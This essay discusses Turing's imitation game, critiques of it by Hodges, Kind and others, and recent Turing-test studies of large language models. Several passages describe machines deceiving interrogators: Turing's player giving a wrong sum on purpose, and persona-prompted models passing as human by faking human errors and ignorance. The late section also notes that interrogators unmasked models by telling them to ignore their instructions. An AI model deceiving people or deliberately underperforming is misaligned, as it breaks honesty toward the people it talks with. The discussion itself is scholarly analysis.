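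Hodges also connects the passage with Turing's homosexuality, so he differs from these writers mainly over how much can be concluded from it. Genova and Lassègue can't both be right, since Genova thinks Turing chose the game on purpose and Lassègue thinks he was unaware of its meaning. Lassègue's claim is very hard to test. Genova's is easier to test, and it fits badly with the rest of the paper, where Turing says almost nothing more about the players' sex.

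Gonçalves looks for the reason in Turing's dispute with Jefferson. In his 1949 lecture, Jefferson argued that the workings of nerves alone could not explain animals or people, because sex hormones "introduce peculiarities of behaviour". His example was a mechanical tortoise, of the kind Grey Walter had proposed, that would move away from bright light or cold. Jefferson said a credulous onlooker might mistake it for a real tortoise, but another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

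Gonçalves suggests that Turing adapted this scene. Where Jefferson used a real tortoise to expose an artificial one, Turing set a real woman beside the machine. If the machine could keep up a woman's side of the conversation, hormones would not be necessary for that kind of behaviour. On this account, the man's success in the opening game would also count against Jefferson's view because, as Hodges says, the man isn't a woman.

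Some evidence supports this. Turing quoted Jefferson's demand that a machine be "charmed by sex", and his list of things that machines supposedly can't do includes falling in love and making someone fall in love with them. Gonçalves points out that the machine's rival has a specified sex in Turing's 1950 test but not in his tests of 1948, 1951 and 1952. He also cites a February 1952 letter in which Turing called Jefferson's part in a broadcast disappointing and immediately went on to worry that people would conclude from his sleeping with men that machines do not think.

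None of this shows that Turing had the tortoise in mind. He doesn't mention it or hormones in the paper, and his pencil marks in the lecture are beside other passages. By the time of the letter, the police were already pursuing him, which gave him a new reason to connect his sexuality with the reception of his ideas. Gonçalves first argued that Turing brought in gender in response to Jefferson, but in 2024 he wrote more cautiously that the design "may have been an ironic response". This could explain why Turing thought of a man and a woman, and it makes the choice less arbitrary than Hodges allows, but the later tests show that Turing could do without the man and woman.

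### How the analogy may have shaped later thinking

Kind leaves open what Turing meant. She argues that the comparison with sex has done harm even if the standard reading is correct, because it has affected how philosophers think about machine intelligence.

In 1950 most people thought of sex as two fixed categories. Kind says that a test modelled on the man-woman game encourages us to treat intelligence the same way, as something a machine either has or lacks. With animals, we talk about intelligence as a matter of degree. The gorilla Koko scored between 70 and 95 on IQ tests, and people compare the parrot Alex with a five-year-old child. If Turing had chosen nationality instead, Canadians, Mexicans and Australians could all have tried to pass as American, and it would have been obvious that contestants can resemble Americans in different respects and to different degrees.

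Kind also thinks the analogy draws attention to superficial signs. Turing's sample question is about hair. A woman who truthfully said she was five foot ten and drove racing cars might well lose to a man who kept to stereotypes. Similarly, fast and faultless arithmetic counts against a player in the machine's version.

Kind's last point is close to Hodges's objection. When the man wins, we conclude only that he is good at pretending, so we are inclined to think that a winning machine is only pretending to be intelligent. Kind connects this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who understands no Chinese produces convincing Chinese replies by following a program's rules. Hodges complains that the analogy between the man-woman game and the machine game misrepresents Turing's principle, and Kind suspects that later critics have absorbed the misrepresentation.

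Kind's claim is about causes, and her own survey makes it difficult to defend. She shows that the standard reference works leave out the man-woman game, so many philosophers must have formed their views of the test without thinking about it. Any game in which a judge picks one of two players will also produce a yes-or-no verdict, while a success rate over many rounds allows for degrees. The point about stereotypes is more convincing as a criticism of the game than as an account of its influence. Kind concedes that worries about pretence would arise with any imitation game, but replies that the focus on sex is probably what leads us to think of imitation games in the first place. It didn't lead Turing to them, since his chess experiment of 1948 was already an imitation game, and he specified that all three human participants were men.

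## Turing's replies to objections and the doubts Hodges finds

Hodges admires the mathematics in Turing's paper more than its philosophy. In his encyclopedia entry *Turing*, Hodges (2002) calls the explanation of computability and discrete-state machines "dryer but stronger" than the imitation game. He thinks that several of Turing's replies to objections are weak or too quick, and that Turing himself was less sure of two of them from 1951.

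### Consciousness and deceit

Jefferson demanded a sonnet written from feeling. Turing replied with the argument about other minds and a sample oral examination. An examiner asks the machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its sonnet, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that kept this up "an easy contrivance". He agreed that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering the question about machines.

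In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges calls Jefferson "a second-rank target" and says the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's views on mind would have made a more serious starting point. He doesn't say which views he means. Wittgenstein treated the question as one about language, and held that we describe only human beings, and things that resemble them, as thinking. Someone who agreed could accept Turing's reliance on outward behaviour and still ask why typed answers are enough of a resemblance.

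Turing had a practical reason to choose Jefferson, whose lecture was recent and public, while Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* did not appear until 1953. Turing and Wittgenstein had argued about the foundations of mathematics in 1939, and a full record of those discussions survives, but Hodges notes no record of them discussing the mind.

Hodges also objects to the part that deceit plays in the game. Turing's player gave 105,621 for 34,957 plus 70,764, instead of 105,721. A person who forgot to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds would get this figure, though Turing doesn't point that out. Turing returns to mistakes under the fifth objection, in reply to critics who say that machines cannot make them. He separates "errors of functioning", which are faults in the equipment, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine in good order states something false. A machine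 that generalises from experience will sometimes make errors of conclusion, whereas the machine in the game gives the wrong sum on purpose.

Deliberate mistakes like this have little to do with fair play as Turing explained it in 1947. The machine in his lecture made mistakes because it attempted problems that no method solves in every case, whereas the machine in the game can find the right answer but gives a wrong one.

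According to Hodges, Turing does not want us to ask whether the computer deceives consciously or why it should wish to, and Hodges sees "a certain lack of seriousness" in this. In The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, he calls it odd that the machine has to assert a falsehood when the human player doesn't. In the harsher 2002 entry, he suggests that a definition of intelligence that depends on deceit is inadequate if we want to treat human consciousness with "moral seriousness".

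This criticism is fair if the game is meant to define thinking, since a machine that thought well and refused to lie would lose. It is weaker if passing is only sufficient for thinking, because a machine has to know something about how people add before it can choose a mistake that an interrogator will believe.

### Thinking and living

The fifth objection lists things that no machine will supposedly ever do. Turing's general answer is that people have seen only machines built for narrow purposes, most with very little storage, and have wrongly concluded that all machines must be like that. One item on the list is enjoying strawberries and cream. Turing says that someone might be able to make a machine that enjoyed them, but that the attempt would be idiotic. He adds that this inability matters because it contributes to others, such as the difficulty of friendship between a machine and a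 person.

This last remark makes it harder to separate thinking from the rest of life. Turing designed the text link to leave bodies out of the contest, but here he admits that bodily pleasures affect how people get on with each other, and therefore what they say. Hodges thinks Turing showed "the least certainty" when he drew the line between intelligence and the senses and actions he wanted to exclude.

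In his biography of Turing, Hodges explains in social terms why thinking is hard to separate from living. N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who studies how the body came to be left out of accounts of intelligence, discusses the passage in *How We Became Posthuman*. In her summary, Hodges portrays Turing as a man who treated the world as a formal puzzle and was largely blind to the difference between saying and doing. She quotes Hodges's point that people may hold back on subjects such as sex, politics or secrets because of "restrictions on what might be done" and not because they lack intelligence.

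In 1950, for example, Turing could not lawfully tell anyone about his work on Enigma, and it was dangerous for him to talk about his love affairs. If an interrogator had asked about either, Turing would have answered evasively for reasons that had nothing to do with his intelligence. A machine that answered the same way would be imitating caution that came from dangers it had never faced.

Hodges's point counts against the idea that typed conversation isolates intelligence. It is a weaker reason to think a machine would fail the imitation game, because the machine only has to write like people who have secrets, and it could learn to do that without having secrets itself.

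### Continuity and randomness

According to the seventh objection, the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine. A nerve impulse can vary in size by any amount, however small, and a small error about one impulse can make a large difference to the next. Turing accepts this and answers with the example of a differential analyser, which calculates with continuously varying quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. If an interrogator asked it for π, a digital computer could not predict its exact answer. But the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

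Hodges says that Turing "simply asserts" here that a program can approximate the brain as closely as we like. Hodges regards this as close to the thesis that every physical process is computable. But Turing makes only the narrower claim that the interrogator cannot take advantage of the difference. Elsewhere in the paper he remarks that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, so he knew that tiny errors can grow. A program that ignored them would soon stop matching a particular brain, but it could still give answers that such a brain might have given.

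Turing deals with randomness in a similar way. He describes a computer with a random element, which makes some choices by the equivalent of throwing a die. He says an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has one, because a machine that based its choices on the digits of π would look much the same. Those digits are computable, so an ordinary program can imitate the random element. Hodges is surprised that Turing never defined "random", since Turing's work in logic and on ciphers had given him good reasons to think about it.

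### The doubts of 1951 to 1954

In 1951 Turing gave a talk on BBC radio that repeated much of the 1950 paper. He explained again that a universal machine can imitate any other machine and applied this to the brain. This time he added that the imitated machine's behaviour must be "in principle predictable by calculation". Nobody knew how to do such a calculation for a brain, he said, and the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes it impossible even in theory.

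In quantum mechanics, a system's state changes in a way that an equation predicts exactly until someone measures the system. The measurement makes the state jump to one of several possible results, and the theory gives only the probability of each. Physicists call this jump "reduction", and they still don't agree on when or how it happens. Turing had known about the problem since his youth. In about 1932, under Eddington's influence, he wrote privately that quantum effects in the brain might explain free will, then studied John von Neumann's book on the foundations of the theory.

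Turing returned to the subject shortly before his death in June 1954. In a letter that Gandy later marked "1953 or 54", he told Gandy he was trying to develop a new version of quantum mechanics and admitted that it wasn't working. After Turing died, Gandy described a puzzle they had discussed, which he called "the Turing Paradox". If we measure a system often enough, it stops changing. In standard theory, the chance that a system has left its starting state after a very short time *t* is roughly *ct*², where *c* is a constant. If we measure it *N* times a second, the chance of a change is about *c*/*N*² in each interval and about *c*/*N* over the whole second, which approaches zero as *N* grows. Physicists now call this the quantum Zeno effect.

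Hodges connects these facts with the 1950 paper. He thinks Turing was probably looking for a theory in which reduction is predictable, so that he could close the gap in his argument that the brain is computable. In a talk published online, *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose*, Hodges (2000) calls the 1951 sentence "a very plausible link" between Turing's work on computability and his late interest in physics.

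This is a reasonable conjecture, but neither letter mentions brains or computers in the parts Hodges quotes. Turing's last postcards to Gandy, in March 1954, hint at ideas about relativity and particle physics, so he may have taken up quantum mechanics as part of a wider return to physics.

It is also unclear how much the caveat weakens the imitation game. Hodges calls the caveat a "possibly fatal flaw" in Turing's argument about the brain. If reduction is purely random, no computer can predict what a given brain will do next. But Turing's 1950 answer about π would still apply, because the computer could choose among likely responses with the right probabilities. The flaw would be fatal to the game only if quantum events in the brain followed a pattern that no program could imitate.

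Hodges finds a second doubt in what Turing said about Gödel's theorem. He reports that Turing was less certain in the 1951 talk that human mistakes resolve the problem. In 1954, in a popular article on solvable and unsolvable problems, Turing wrote that Gödel's theorem shows the need for "common sense" in interpreting axioms. Hodges stresses that this time Turing didn't say a machine could have common sense too. In the 2000 talk, Hodges calls the remark rather lame and suspects Turing "was never completely sure that he had dealt with the problem".

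The article is weak evidence for this suspicion. It was about pure mathematics, and Turing had no particular reason to bring up machine intelligence in it. He also didn't say that machines lack common sense. The 1951 caveat is better evidence, because Turing added it to an argument he had published a year earlier without it.

### The quarrel with Copeland over oracles

Hodges credits Copeland with drawing attention to the 1951 caveat but disagrees with him about what it means. As Hodges describes it, Copeland connects the caveat with the oracle of Turing's 1938 thesis, the imaginary device that answers questions no machine can answer. In a 1999 article in *Scientific American*, Copeland and Proudfoot suggested that engineers might one day build an oracle. They illustrated it as a black box that measures an electrical quantity to any number of binary places.

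Hodges replies that "Turing imagined nothing of the sort". Turing wrote that he would not go further into the nature of the oracle "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine", and Hodges points out that Copeland omitted those words when quoting the sentence. Turing did define "oracle-machines", which stop at certain points to consult the oracle, but Hodges compares them with the "choice machines" of 1936, which stop and wait for a person to decide something. Both are only partly mechanical. Hodges adds that Turing never mentioned oracles in his postwar discussions of mind and machine, though in 1951 he did mention Eddington and quantum mechanics.

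Copeland's idea has some mathematical support. Only a tiny fraction of infinite sequences of digits are computable, so a truly random source would almost certainly produce one that no Turing machine could. In that sense, a random element would take the brain beyond the computable, and a later reader could call that element an oracle. But Hodges has better evidence about what Turing had in mind, because Turing himself gave quantum indeterminacy as the reason for the doubt in the broadcast.

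### Penrose and the full test

Penrose combines the two subjects that troubled Turing. Hodges summarises his argument roughly as follows:

1. Gödel's theorem shows that we can see the truth of statements that a given system of rules cannot prove.
2. The mind therefore does something that no computer can do.
3. The mind depends entirely on the physical brain.
4. Some physical process in the brain must therefore be uncomputable.
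5. The laws of physics that we know are computable, so this process must belong to something we don't yet understand, and reduction is the best candidate.

Gödel accepted the second step but not the third. Penrose concludes from the whole argument that no computer will ever behave with true intelligence or pass what Hodges calls "the full Turing test".

If Turing's reply about human mistakes is right, the argument fails at the second step. The logician Martin Davis endorsed this reply against Penrose in 2000. In his notes to the 2000 talk, Hodges regrets that Davis makes it seem that Penrose didn't know about the reply, when Penrose had argued against it at length. Penrose believes that mathematical truths exist independently of us and that mathematicians can come to see them, so he considers their occasional mistakes irrelevant. Other critics doubt the first step. A Gödel sentence is true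 only if the system is consistent, and we might be unable to tell whether a set of rules as complicated as a human mathematician's is consistent.

Even if the brain does something uncomputable, a computer could in principle pass any test with a time limit. The imaginary machine that looks up its replies would pass, and everything it does is computable. Penrose must therefore also claim that human understanding shows in conversation in ways that no practical program can copy.

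Hodges is sympathetic to Penrose. He says in the 2000 talk that Penrose's views are considered absurd by most scientists, "though not by me". His reading of Turing also changed. In the biography, he wrote that in 1936 Turing turned towards what machines can do, and he treated the 1951 sentence about Eddington as a curious echo of Turing's youth. By 2000 he dated the turn to about 1941 and thought the sentence needed "more serious analysis". He knew about the sentence before Penrose published on the subject, but gave it more importance afterwards.

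### Turing tests with language models

Hodges himself writes in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook that it is "doubtful" whether anyone has made real progress towards actual artificial intelligence. The remark is undated. The page mentions a news story from 2008, so he was still editing it then, but the remark may be older. Large language models, which learn to produce text from huge quantities of writing, have since made it outdated.

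The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first released their results in 2025. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they describe 1,023 games with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The researchers gave some models a "persona" prompt, with instructions to write like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran 396 fifteen-minute games with new players. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person.

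| Machine player | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21 | not tested |

An interrogator guessing at random would take the machine for the human half the time. With the persona prompt, all three of the newer models did at least that well, and interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than the actual people. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figure of 70 per cent correct identifications after five minutes is part of his forecast, not the test. Interrogators were right in only 64 per cent of GPT-4.5's games without a persona, so even then it met Turing's figure, and his forecast came true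 about 25 years late.

The models succeeded partly through the kind of pretence that bothers Hodges. Bergen told UC San Diego that they won by making mistakes as a human would, much as Turing's player did with the sum. Jones and Bergen found that not knowing something was among the more reliable signs that a player was human. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The researchers conclude that the test now measures how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is.

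The results on thinking and living are mixed. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games, probably because people have written so much about such experiences. But in an earlier test with rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen (2026) mention in *Cultural Competence in Context*, a model fluent in climbing slang could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

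Segersven and Henttonen ran their own test in Finnish in May 2026, expecting the model to fail because it had been trained on much less Finnish than English. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions. In 36 games without a time limit, the judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but only 2 of the 23 judgements made on that basis were correct. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but each judge asked only about five questions while also answering another judge's. The program also gave the model the length of the human's answer. With so few games, the result doesn't rule out that judges are right three times in five.

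A five-minute game between strangers leaves much untested. Jones and Bergen suggest trying conversations of an hour or more, recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback. Their interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions, so skilled questioners might catch more machines. But it is uncertain whether experience helps. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of knowledge about language models, while *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites evidence that experienced judges do better. The format may also matter. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into group discussions where everyone judged everyone else, and found that the models passed as human only some of the time.

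None of these tests settles Penrose's claim, because few interrogators asked about the mathematical understanding he bases it on. They do show that a machine can hold an ordinary conversation without whatever he thinks the brain adds.

Hodges also remarks in the Scrapbook that Turing's thesis implies that machines could surpass human abilities as well as match them. If the brain thinks by working as a discrete-state machine, nothing restricts a computer to a brain's storage and speed. He adds that Turing imagined machine intelligence growing rapidly once it reached a "critical mass". Turing's own comparison with an atomic pile is more limited. He says that most minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory, and he asks whether anyone could make a machine that does the same.
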